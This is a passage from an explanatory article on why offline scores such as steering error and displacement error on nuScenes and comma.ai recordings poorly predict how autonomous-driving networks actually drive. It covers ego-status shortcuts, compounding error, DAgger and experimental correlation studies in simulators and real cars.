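| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

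Without ego status, both camera planners had a larger displacement error than a car that keeps going straight. With ego status, they only matched Ego-MLP. However, Ego-MLP hit the road edge almost twice as often as UniAD, as the last column shows. A car that stays still could also score well on that measure, because it would rarely hit anything.

Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank pictures. Its detection of vehicles and lanes failed completely, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. The same test on VAD without ego status raised the error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres, so the network could learn to use the cameras when it lacked that information. For the version with ego status, halving the reported speed raised the error to 3.19 metres, far more than blanking the pictures did. This result is less damning than it looks, since a slower car should cover less ground and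 a planner has to rely on its speedometer to some extent.

A model can score well without using the road ahead largely because most of the recorded driving is straight. The car was going straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data and in 87% of the samples used for evaluation. In such scenes, keeping the same speed and direction for three seconds is usually about right. Li and colleagues found that learning about the road could even worsen a planner's average scores. When they trained a simple camera planner to map the road as well, its displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, while its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns were too rare for this improvement to lower the overall collision rate, which rose.

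Zhai and colleagues called for test scenes that separate good planners from bad ones more clearly. Li and colleagues went further, arguing that the scores of planners that use ego status are not directly comparable, and that better datasets and more varied measures were more urgent than new records on nuScenes. They also asked researchers to check where ego status enters a network. UniAD and VAD both fed it into the part that processes images, which earlier comparisons had overlooked. Adding ego status there alone cut UniAD's error from 1.03 to 0.66 metres.

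### The score after 2023

In response, benchmarks have shifted towards simulated driving, rare situations and measures such as progress and collision avoidance, according to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, scores a planned path by its consequences instead of its distance from the human driver's path. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NAVSIM replaced nuScenes as the standard offline test from 2025 onward. Some researchers kept nuScenes but changed what they report. For example, *PrismAD* (2026) adds a separate set of turning scenes, and *VeriDrive* (2026) includes how often the path crosses the road boundary.

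The old score is still widely used, though. The same survey that describes NAVSIM as the new standard also found that nuScenes was the benchmark reported most often among the methods it covers. Another survey, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), lists nuScenes displacement errors for many models from 2025 and 2026, the lowest at 0.22 metres.

Newer papers often discuss this weakness more openly. *VLGA* (2026) focuses on results without ego status, because a planner that has ego status can do so well by simply extrapolating the car's motion. *MOVER* (November 2026) reports as its main result an error of 0.28 metres for a version whose planner receives no ego status. But its image processing still uses signals from the car, much as UniAD's did, so that result doesn't come from cameras alone.

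Planners without neural networks can use the shortcut too. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), a textbook planner that starts from the measured speed and acceleration has an error of 0.735 metres on nuScenes, against 0.947 for UniAD's planner, calculated the same way. The paper attributes part of this advantage to a score that rewards knowing the car's current motion.

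### Should a car know its own speed?

Ego status is still a useful input for planners. A car already measures its speed, and a planner without that measurement has to estimate from camera images how far the car will travel in the next second. In the CARLA experiments above, removing the speed input cut the single-frame network's completed trips from 42.7% to 9.2%. Li and colleagues state that they do not oppose these inputs. Motion history is also common in current designs. For example, the planner in *AutoE2E* (2026), which its developers intend for deployment, receives 6.4 seconds of it alongside six camera views.

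The fault lies mainly in the test, where a model can score as well by copying as by looking at the road. Copying no longer works on harder recordings. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on more varied traffic, and AD-MLP had the highest displacement error. It also drove worst in simulation, with a success rate of 1%. The paper uses this result to defend offline scores on sufficiently difficult data. That seems fair, but five planners are few, and ranking one very poor planner last is little evidence of how well the score would rank the good ones.

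Even on easy recordings, researchers can measure how well a model would score by copying alone. They can score a network that receives only the car's motion, or run the full model on blank images and see whether its error changes. Steering models need an equivalent baseline, which takes almost no computation. On the comma.ai files, this baseline is the error from repeating the last recorded angle. Any model that receives past steering or several frames should have to beat it, particularly in the frames where the driver starts to turn.

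## Why can a model that predicts steering accurately drift out of its lane?

A network can beat that baseline, use the road ahead as it should, and still leave its lane when it drives. Suppose it steers slightly too far left on a straight highway. If it doesn't steer back, the car keeps moving left, and within seconds the camera shows the lane line too close and the road at a slight angle. The human driver rarely let the car get into that position, so the network has trained on few images like this one. Its next error will probably be larger, which would move the car into a position even rarer in the training data.

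The underlying problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the model meets when it drives. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the standard example of an expert who always drove near the centre of the road, so that the model never saw how to come back from the side. Written as averages, the two errors look almost the same:

offline error = average of ℓ(s) over s from d_driver

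error while driving = average of ℓ(s) over s from d_model

Here s is a situation, ℓ(s) is the model's error in it, d_driver is the mix of situations the human driver gets into, and d_model is the mix the model gets into. Testing on new trips by human drivers, however carefully chosen, measures only the average error over d_driver.

Researchers call the growth of errors as a car drives compounding error. Guan and colleagues describe it as a weakness of behaviour cloning that navigation commands did not remove. It remains a concern. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the case for further training with a car that is slightly off centre and gradually leaves the drivable area.

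### Half a degree to the left

A small steady error is enough to take a car out of its lane. Take a car on a straight, flat road at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with 2.67 metres between its axles and a 15:1 steering ratio. In every frame the network holds the steering wheel 0.5° too far left, and nothing corrects it. Ignoring tyre slip, the angle at the tyres (δ), the curvature of the path (κ) and the sideways distance after t seconds (y) are:

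δ = 0.5° / 15 ≈ 0.033° ≈ 0.00058 radians

κ = tan δ / 2.67 ≈ 0.00022 per metre

y ≈ ½ · κ · (30t)²

That curvature is a bend with a radius of about 4.6 kilometres, which a passenger would hardly notice. But after 5 seconds the car is about 2.5 metres off its intended path. A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so it starts to leave the lane after just over 3 seconds.

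If the network instead steers 0.5° too far left in one frame and 0.5° too far right in the next, at twenty frames a second, each error cancels most of the effect of the one before.

| Time | Always 0.5° left | Alternating 0.5° left and right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 cm | 0.5 cm |
| 3 seconds | 88 cm | 1.5 cm |
| 5 seconds | 245 cm | 2.5 cm |

Both networks have an MAE and an RMSE of 0.5°, yet one ends up a hundred times further from its line than the other. That MAE would beat the best comma.ai result in the earlier table, the 0.70° that Hou and colleagues reported.

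The calculation assumes that the network doesn't react as the lane line gets closer in the camera image. If the network steers back by 1° for every metre the car is off centre, and straightens up in time, the car settles half a metre to the left, where the correction cancels the error. At 2° per metre, it settles 25 centimetres to the left. The car's path therefore depends heavily on how strongly the network corrects, and a recording of well-centred driving contains few frames that test this.

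Judging a model by its steering angles also assumes that the angle alone determines the car's path. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a real car's path also depends on the car's dynamics, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. On a sloping road, even the angle that was right for the driver's car could take another car off course. This was one reason later versions of PilotNet output a path, which a separate controller follows.

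The drifting car soon reaches positions that are uncommon in recorded driving. In the same paper, NVIDIA's drivers typically wandered around the lane centre with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If their offsets followed a bell curve, their cars were more than 60 centimetres off centre in about 3 frames out of 1,000. The car in the calculation drifts that far in two and a half seconds. The paper's precision score for human drivers implies a larger typical deviation, 34 centimetres, which would raise the share to about 8%. Even then, a human driver that far off centre is probably coming back or keeping away from a lorry, while the drifting car is still turning away from the centre, at almost 1° to the lane.

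### Ten centimetres off centre

A model can drift even if it perfectly predicts what a human would do. Harald Schäfer, comma.ai's chief technology officer, showed this with a thought experiment in 2021. On a long, straight highway, a driver in the exact centre of the lane will most likely go straight on, and so will a driver who is 10 centimetres off centre. Such a model therefore goes straight on in both cases. Its error on the recording is zero, but it has no tendency to return to the centre.

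On a real road, small disturbances such as wind or a delay in the steering are always moving the car. Suppose each one shifts the car 10 centimetres left or right at random, and the model never steers back. After n disturbances, the car's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the centre is 10 · √n centimetres, which reaches the 95-centimetre margin after about 90 disturbances.

comma.ai tested a model of this kind in a simulator that warps real video to match the simulated car's movements. The model mostly predicted the human's path correctly but didn't stay on it well, and simulated wind and steering lag made its driving far worse. The company's later blog post *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes the result as a slow drift away from the desired path.

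Drivers let the car wander and correct it now and then. If they never corrected small offsets, they would drift out of their lanes too. Recordings therefore contain some steering back towards the centre, and a perfect predictor would reproduce a weak, averaged version of it.

But these corrections are tiny. In the car above, moving 10 centimetres sideways in two seconds means holding the steering wheel about a quarter of a degree to one side for a second, then to the other side for a second. That is well below the 0.70° average error of the best comma.ai result. A network could omit the corrections that keep the car in its lane, and its score would barely change.

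### The bound of T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly errors can compound. Let T be the number of decisions in a trip, so that a minute at 20 decisions a second has T = 1,200. Each step has a cost between 0, when all is well, and 1, when things are as bad as they can be. J is the expected total cost of the trip. Finally, ε is the probability that the model chooses a different action from the driver, averaged over the situations the driver gets into. Then:

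J(model) ≤ J(driver) + T²ε

Over T steps, the chance that the model makes at least one mistake is at most Tε. Until the first mistake, the car is exactly where the driver would have taken it, so the model's error rate is still ε. After the mistake, the car may be in a situation that the recordings never covered, where a low ε does not guarantee accurate steering. At worst, the loss is 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T. The expected added loss is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

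With one mistake in 10,000 decisions, a one-minute trip has Tε = 0.12 and T²ε = 144. Tε is the number of mistakes expected from the offline error rate, while T²ε allows for 144 bad steps, or about seven seconds of driving. Doubling the length of the trip doubles Tε to 0.24 and quadruples T²ε to 576.

A follow-up by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, states when the cost grows more slowly:

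J(model) ≤ J(driver) + uTε

In this version, ε is the error rate in the situations that the model itself gets into. The new term, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to Tε. On a mountain road with no barrier, the expert may be unable to recover from one wrong action. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

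T²ε is a worst case. It comes close to being true of a car that goes into a ditch at its first mistake and stays there: with the numbers above, that car would spend about 70 of its 1,200 steps in the ditch on average, or half the bound. Most steering errors on a wide highway lane do far less harm. (The square in the earlier drift calculation has nothing to do with this one. It comes from the geometry of a car turning at a constant rate.)

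In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) questioned whether learning from recordings alone has to be this bad. They proved that, for a given number of recorded trips, the extra error grows in proportion to T instead of T² when the model is trained with logarithmic loss, which gives a larger penalty the lower the probability the model assigned to the expert's action. Methods that let the model drive and ask an expert for corrections can't improve on that without further assumptions.

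Foster and colleagues' proof requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a model that could in principle match the expert exactly. A steering network that receives only one camera image can't meet the second condition if the driver also looked in the mirrors. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the trained models worse relative to the expert. Still, they accept that copying from recordings is probably unstable in practice and that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

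*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth in error to the inability to get back on track after a mistake. In the worst case it considers, even being able to ask the expert questions doesn't help. So the advantage of training on situations the model itself gets into depends on the task, and above all on whether mistakes are recoverable. Lane keeping looks well suited to this training, because a driver can usually bring a car back from a metre off line.

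### A steering angle is never exactly right

These bounds are useless for steering angles if ε counts every difference from the driver's action as a mistake. A network that outputs 2.31° where the driver held 2.30° would then be wrong, and because a network will almost never match the driver exactly, ε would be close to 1.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when actions are continuous, such as steering, a model's error while acting can exceed its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when disturbances die out by themselves, if both the expert and the model respond smoothly and without randomness.

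In their proof, two machines respond differently to the same commands, and each has an expert who controls it well. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which machine the model will have to control. A model that copies the experts closely will make one of the machines unstable, and small errors will then grow. Sending no commands would be safe on both machines, but it would not copy the experts well. In their simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually gave better results than every trained model.

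Simchowitz and colleagues built that system to be hard, so it is weak evidence of how often a steering network would fail this way. Even with plain behaviour cloning, errors compound little if the expert's recordings cover enough of the situations around the usual path. Models that commit to several actions at a time, or choose among actions at random in a suitable way, can also avoid the problem. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that under certain stability conditions, and with a suitably smooth model, the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

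A low average error can hide a few large errors that matter. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that large errors at a few moments can make a system unstable, however accurate the model is on the expert's path afterwards. For example, a steering network could be nearly perfect for an hour and still leave its lane because of large errors during one second under a bridge.

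### Teaching a model to steer back

The usual remedies add situations the driver didn't get into to the training data, along with the steering needed to correct them. In the 1980s, Pomerleau did this for ALVINN by transforming its training images so that the car appeared to be away from the centre of the road, and pairing them with steering angles that would bring it back.

NVIDIA's first road car used the same idea. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) warn in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that if a model learns only from recordings of human driving, "the car will slowly drift off the road". They mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. A picture from the left camera looks like what the middle one would record if the car were further left, so it can serve as an off-centre example. Its label is a steering command that would return the car to the correct position within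 two seconds. For the highway car above, the label for a camera half a metre left of centre would initially steer roughly 1.3° further to the right.

NVIDIA's software simulated views from positions without a camera, and from a car pointing slightly the wrong way, by warping the nearest camera's picture as if everything below the horizon lay on flat ground. On a typical local drive, the trained network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. If each takeover by the human driver lasted six seconds, as NVIDIA assumed in its simulator, that is about one takeover every five minutes. The network also steered for 10 miles of highway without a takeover.

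The training examples have to include the right kinds of displacement. In an early test, a small robot called Husky followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. Its network had trained on sideways shifts but not on rotated views. Once NVIDIA's team added rotations with the matching corrections, the robot could drive on the path. Corrected steering labels soon became standard for real cars. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) notes that few projects had steered a real car and that all of those used corrected labels.

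Warping recorded video distorts poles, trees and other cars, because they don't lie flat on the ground. In mid-2019, NVIDIA's networks kept improving in a simulator that warped video this way, while their driving on real roads became less stable. Bojarski and colleagues explained in a 2020 paper that the networks had learned to use the distortions, which indicate how far the simulated car is from the path the human drove.

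To measure this, the team recorded the same highway twice, with the driver near the left edge of the lane and then near the right edge. A sound network should hold the same lane position in simulations built from either recording. The affected networks moved towards the human driver's side, often by more than half of the driver's offset. When the team trained networks to follow hand-marked lane centres instead of the driver's path, the effect fell below 5%, and the networks drove very well on the road. Anyone who trains on comma.ai's 2016 recordings runs a similar risk, because the car had one camera and every off-centre view has to be made by warping its images.

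#### Disturbing the driver

Another way to get corrections is to record real ones. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) found that three cameras alone didn't make their models robust enough. During part of the recording, they added a false signal to the steering so that the car slowly drifted to one side and the driver had to bring it back. They trained only on the driver's own steering, so the model learned to recover from the drift without learning to cause it.

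Only 12 minutes of their two hours of simulated driving had this disturbance, but it made a large difference:

| Test | Without disturbed driving | With disturbed driving |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed, training town | 56% | 88% |
| Trips completed, new town | 22% | 64% |
| Interventions per run, one-fifth-scale truck | 8.67 | 0.67 |
| Missed turns, one-fifth-scale truck | 24.4% | 0% |

The truck figures are averages over only three runs, though the gap is wide. The drivers found the work exhausting, and it is hard to imagine doing it in real traffic at 108 km/h. Nobody can add it to a public recording afterwards, either.

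#### Letting the model make the mistakes

The disturbances a researcher chooses may differ from the mistakes a particular model makes. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011 to deal with this. Researchers first train a model on an expert's driving, then let it drive and record what the expert would have done in each situation it gets into. They add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new model, and repeat.

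One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A simple model chose the steering five times a second from a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. When all the laps came from the human player, extra laps brought no improvement because they were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

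Their other game, Super Mario Bros., shows the gap in the data even more plainly. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. A model trained only on the expert's play would get stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. Models that trained on their own attempts learned to get out.

DAgger has a guarantee of the form uTε, where ε is the error of the best available model on all the situations collected. If the network is too limited to learn the recoveries, ε is large and the guarantee is weak. The number of training rounds the guarantee requires grows roughly with uT, although far fewer were enough in the kart game.

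The harder requirement is an expert who can supply the right action while a half-trained model is driving. In Super Tux Kart, a kart that falls off the track is returned to the middle of it. In a real car, a person would have to sit behind a wheel that the network controls and indicate the correct steering angle, without feeling the car respond to their input, while the car heads for the side of the road.

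For this reason, researchers often use on-policy training, in which the model learns from situations its own driving produces, usually in a simulator. The model drives a simulated car, and another program supplies the action that would bring it back to a good path. Yang and colleagues trace the current practice of labelling a model's own driving back to DAgger. But the results depend on how accurate the simulator is. A model can learn to exploit flaws in the simulated images, as NVIDIA's did, or learn recoveries that fail in a car that steers more slowly than the simulated one.

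A model that has learned to recover may also score worse on a recording. If the driver is 10 centimetres left of centre and holds the wheel straight, a model that steers right to return to the centre gets an error, while one that carries straight on gets none. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern among three models compared at comma.ai. The one trained only on recordings had the lowest offline error but failed 19 of 24 lane-centring tests.

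## How closely has steering error tracked driving quality in experiments?

comma.ai's comparison covered only three models, too few to tell how often the lowest steering error belongs to a poor driver. Codevilla and colleagues compared 45. They trained steering networks in the CARLA simulator, measured each one's error on recordings, and then let it drive.

### Forty-five networks in CARLA

A program with access to the map and the exact position of every car and pedestrian drove the car in the recordings. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed down for turns. The networks learned to copy its steering, while the program still supplied the throttle and brake values. The 45 networks varied in depth, in the penalty for errors during training, and in the amount and type of training data. Codevilla and colleagues tested each network at 11 stages of training.

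In each test, the simulated car attempted 25 trips through traffic to a set destination. The main results come from a town and weather that were new to all the networks. For each offline score, the team kept only the better half of the networks by that score and calculated the correlation between the score and the share of trips completed. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The table leaves out the minus signs, which only reflect that lower errors went with more completed trips.

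| Offline score | Test recording | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, steering disturbed at times | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Thresholded relative error | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Quantised error | Front camera | 0.65 |

Squared error on ordinary front-camera footage had the weakest correlation, and this is very close to how researchers usually score models on public recordings. (RMSE ranks models in the same order.) To see what 0.39 means in practice, take two of these networks at random. If both scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the one with the lower error also drives better is

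P = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. For 0.39 this gives 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For 0.77 it gives 78%.

Changing the test recording nearly doubled the correlation between squared error and driving results, from 0.39 to 0.77. The extra cameras faced 30 degrees to the left and right, and the disturbances pushed the car off its path, so both added views that a good driver rarely gets. The improvement fits the explanation of drift in the previous section. Twenty-five trips give only a rough estimate of a success rate, which weakens any correlation, but this does not explain the low figure of 0.39, because squared error reached 0.77 against driving results that were just as rough.

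Discarding the worse half of the networks probably lowered the correlations, which tend to shrink when the models are more alike. The 0.39 correlation therefore applies to choosing among reasonably accurate networks. Squared error would probably be better at separating these networks from much worse ones.

#### Scores that count mistakes

Quantised error turns every steering angle into one of three choices:

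Q(x) = left if x < −σ, straight if −σ ≤ x < σ, right if x ≥ σ

The score is the share of frames in which the network's choice differs from the driver's. Suppose the threshold σ is 2°. If the driver steers 3° right and the network 9° right, both count as "right" and there is no error. If the driver steers 1° right and the network 3° right, only the network's steering counts as "right", so there is an error.

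Thresholded relative error lets the allowed gap grow with the driver's angle. It is the share of frames in which

|âᵢ − aᵢ| ≥ α · |aᵢ|

With α at 0.1, the network's prediction has to be within 2° of the driver's angle when the driver steers 20°, but within 0.1° when the driver steers 1°. On a straight stretch, where the driver's angle is zero, every prediction counts as a mistake. Even networks that drive well therefore have high error rates on this measure. One network completed 24 of its 25 trips in the town where it had trained, although it was outside the limit on 89% of frames there.

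Codevilla and colleagues also tried weighting each error by the car's speed and summing the weighted errors over several frames. Summing should catch the steady drift described earlier. To their surprise, neither change gave a stronger correlation than plain absolute error. Perhaps slow drift caused few of the failures in these towns, where the car had to turn at junctions.

Two of the networks had similar errors on the recording but drove very differently. One was trained on front-camera images with a squared-error penalty, the other on images from three cameras with an absolute-error penalty. Plots of their predictions over time showed that both often missed the driver's steering angle, with no obvious difference in quality except for one large error by the front-camera network in a turn. In driving trials, the front-camera network could go straight for a while but crashed every time, typically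 because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The three-camera network completed most of its trips.

#### Picking the best network

Codevilla and colleagues tested whether offline error can identify the best of a few training options, which is usually what a researcher needs to know. They varied one training choice at a time, six in all, and checked in both towns whether the network with the best offline score was also the best driver. The network with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the one with the lowest squared error was in 6. Picking at random would have been right in nearly 5 on average, since some comparisons had only two options and some ended in ties.

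One of these comparisons shows that squared error can be erratic. Its four networks differ only in regularisation, the measures used to keep a network from memorising its training images. One such measure is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

| Regularisation | Squared error, familiar town | Trips completed | Squared error, new town | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
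| None | 0.0014 | 23 of 25 | 0.0092 | 2 of 25 |
| Mild dropout | 0.0010 | 21 of 25 | 0.0074 | 5 of 25 |
| High dropout | 0.0007 | 19 of 25 | 0.0166 | 1 of 25 |
| High dropout and altered images | 0.0013 | 22 of 25 | 0.0051 | 9 of 25 |

Ranking the four networks by squared error gives the same order as ranking them by driving quality in the new town, but the reverse order in the familiar town. All four drove well in the familiar town, and a gap of four trips in 25 could easily be luck, so the reversal is not strong evidence that lower error made the driving worse. It does suggest that squared error is little help in choosing between networks that are all fairly good.

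The team could not repeat the driving tests with real cars. On real footage from the Berkeley dataset, they compared three existing networks that chose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. The networks were almost equally accurate on straight driving, at 90.0% to 90.4%, but ranged from 32.4% to 50.7% on turns. Most of that difference is not visible in their overall accuracy, which ranged from 78.0% to 83.3%.

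### The Udacity networks in a simulator

The networks in CARLA were trained on simulated images. Ul Haq and colleagues used PreScan, another simulator, to test three networks trained on Udacity's real footage (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda). They generated 90 scenarios that combined different road shapes, weather, traffic and roadside objects. In each scenario, the simulator first produced a drive with correct steering angles, which served as the recording for the offline test. Then the network drove the same scenario itself, and the team measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane.

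They set a limit for each test. A network passed offline if its MAE was below 0.1 in the dataset's units, which they read as 2.5°, and it passed the driving test if it stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two tests disagreed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. Added together, the results for the three networks are:

| | Passed driving test | Failed driving test |
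|---|---|---|
| Passed offline test | 44 | 150 |
| Failed offline test | 2 | 74 |

Almost all the disagreements were failures that the offline test missed. In one scenario, the error stayed below 1° in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. The only two false alarms were very close to the limits, and the team found that those cars would have drifted too far on a longer road. The first version of the experiment, which Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, had similar results. Across 50 scenarios, the offline and online tests disagreed in 44% for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, with no false alarms.

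Of the networks' 76 runs with bad offline scores, 74 (97%) also failed when driving. However, the networks failed 83% of all their driving tests, so predicting failure would usually have been right whatever the score. The good scores are more troubling because 77% of the 194 runs that passed offline failed when driving, which is hardly better than the overall rate.

The counts also depend on where the limits are set. Ul Haq and colleagues derived the 2.5° offline limit from a car at 30 km/h that gets one metre off course in 2.7 seconds. This calculation assumes the car travels in a straight line at 2.5° to the road. A car whose front tyres are 2.5° off keeps turning, and would be about four metres off course after the same time. If the angles are tyre angles, the limit was far too loose, and a stricter one would have caught more failures. The team reports that halving the limit changed the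 counts but not the conclusion. Their rank correlations, which need no limit, were below 0.5 for all three networks.

Some of the failures may also come from the simulator's images. The team compared the networks' errors on simulated drives with their errors on similar stretches of Udacity footage, and considered them close enough because they differed by less than 0.1 on average. But the differences were large relative to the networks' usual errors. The average difference was 0.027 for Autumn, whose MAE on the real recording was only 0.034, and 0.080 for Chauffeur, whose MAE was 0.055. So the networks probably drove worse in PreScan than they would have on a sunny Californian road.

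Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions, such as a road type or weather, in which the offline test could replace the driving test. Their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time, and it applied to only one network, Chauffeur. Disagreement was easier to predict. For another network, Autumn, the two tests disagreed in about 95% of scenarios on curved roads.

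#### A second look at the failures

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the first version of the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They objected that the correct angles came from a program that stayed on the road, so its camera recorded different images from those the network received as its car drifted off. They also objected to averaging the error over a whole scenario, because a few seconds of bad steering before a crash may barely change the average.

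In their own version, they looked only at the images just before a failure, both in a simulator and with a radio-controlled car. They used the label of the most similar training image as the correct angle for each image. Large steering errors now coincided with most failures, and there were few false alarms.

This is good evidence that the failures are visible in individual steering predictions. But the images came from the network's own driving, so someone had to let the network fail to collect them, and a public recording has few images like them. The result is therefore easier to reconcile with the earlier experiments than it seems. It is also consistent with the improvement from 0.39 to 0.77 in CARLA, where the extra cameras supplied some of the missing views.

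### Gravel roads in Estonia

Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) at the University of Tartu describe their study, *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, as the first to examine the correlation between steering error and driving quality with a real car. They recorded more than 500 kilometres of human driving in a Lexus RX 450h on the tracks of Rally Estonia, which are mostly narrow gravel roads. They used this data to train 11 versions of NVIDIA's PilotNet to predict the steering-wheel angle, some from camera images and others from laser-scanner images.

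The networks then steered the Lexus along a 4.3-kilometre stretch in both directions, at 80% of the speed a human had driven there. A safety driver took over whenever the car seemed to be in danger. The team left out interventions at junctions and for oncoming traffic, which the networks had not learned to handle. Over 17 test runs, the MAE on a recording of the same road in a similar season had a correlation of −0.76 with the distance driven per intervention. The smoothness measure that Eraqi called whiteness correlated about as strongly, at −0.72. The sum of the two had a correlation of −0.82, but the improvement over MAE alone was not statistically significant.

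The correlation of −0.76 is much stronger than the one for squared error in CARLA, and somewhat stronger than the 0.61 for absolute error. The task was also simpler, because the networks only had to follow a road. But eight of the 17 runs had equipment problems. In four, the team had accidentally swapped the red and blue channels of the camera images, and in the other four, the laser scanner was in a different place than during training. These runs had high offline errors and frequent interventions, which strengthens the correlation.

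The published results for each run make it possible to recalculate the figure without them:

| Runs included | Number of runs | Correlation of MAE with distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.76 |
| Without the equipment problems | 9 | −0.71 |
| Also without networks trained on the test road | 7 | −0.50 |

Seven runs are too few for a reliable estimate, and −0.50 could be due to chance. But those runs are the closest to what a researcher faces when choosing between sound networks for a new road, and the offline score seems least informative in that situation.

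#### Steering angles against paths

*Comparing Output Modalities in End-to-End Driving* (Aidla, 2022), a master's thesis from the same laboratory, compared networks that output a steering angle with networks that output a path. A simple controller converted each path into a steering angle, so the offline error of both types could be measured in degrees. Six networks each drove about 20 kilometres on a rally track near Elva, at half the human speed.

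| Network | Offline MAE | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle, version 1 | 7.70° | 18 |
| Steering angle, version 2 | 7.26° | 12 |
| Steering angle, trained on the test road | 6.56° | 10 |
| Path, version 1 | 10.82° | 6 |
| Path, version 2 | 12.01° | 10 |
| Path, trained on the test road | 10.30° | 8 |

The steering-angle networks had a lower average offline error than the path networks (7.17° against 11.04°) but needed more interventions, 40 against 24, over about 60 kilometres each. Choosing by offline error alone would therefore have meant choosing the wrong type. The path networks also stayed closer to the human driver's line, averaging 44 centimetres from it against 54, and completed more of the turns at crossroads. However, they were jerkier, both on the recording and on the road.

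Among the three steering-angle networks, lower error went with fewer interventions. Ranking the path networks by error also gives nearly the same order as ranking them by interventions. The relationship reverses only when all six networks are combined, with a correlation of about −0.5 between offline error and interventions.

Aidla attributes the path networks' advantage to better road positioning and better recovery from mistakes, and warns that the conversion to steering angles may have inflated their offline error. The two types were also trained differently, because the method that worked best for one worked badly for the other. The gap in interventions is not conclusive, because a split at least as uneven as 40 to 24 would happen about 6% of the time if both types were equally good and every intervention were independent.

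### It depends which models are compared

The Estonian results suggest that steering error is most useful for comparing versions of the same design. *iPad* (2025), a newer paper, offers similar evidence. It reports a negative correlation between displacement error and simulated driving scores across 20 training stages of one planner. Taken at face value, this means the stages with smaller errors tended to drive better.

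The relationship is harder to find when the designs differ more. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight planning methods and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving performance in simulation, with a p-value of 0.43. With so few methods, only a correlation of about 0.74 or more would be statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) used a larger set of simulated experiments and found an even weaker correlation than earlier studies had.

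Lower error does not guarantee better driving even among variants of the same design. *Lao Siji* (November 2026) adapted comma.ai's openpilot software to drive in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. One variant, trained for longer on recorded driving, had the lowest displacement error in its group but also added the most scenes scored zero for an at-fault failure. Its overall driving score did not clearly change.

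It is unclear how far the simulated figures apply to real roads. Codevilla and colleagues expected the correlation to be weak there too, but were less sure about the details and called for a similar study with real cars. The Tartu experiments are a start, but they tested only a few networks on quiet country roads.

### Driving scores disagree too

All these correlations treat the driving result as the truth, yet there are several ways to measure driving. Codevilla and colleagues calculated three and compared them with each other:

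| Driving scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trips completed and distance covered towards the destination | 0.80 |
| Trips completed and kilometres between infractions | 0.77 |
| Distance covered and kilometres between infractions | 0.44 |

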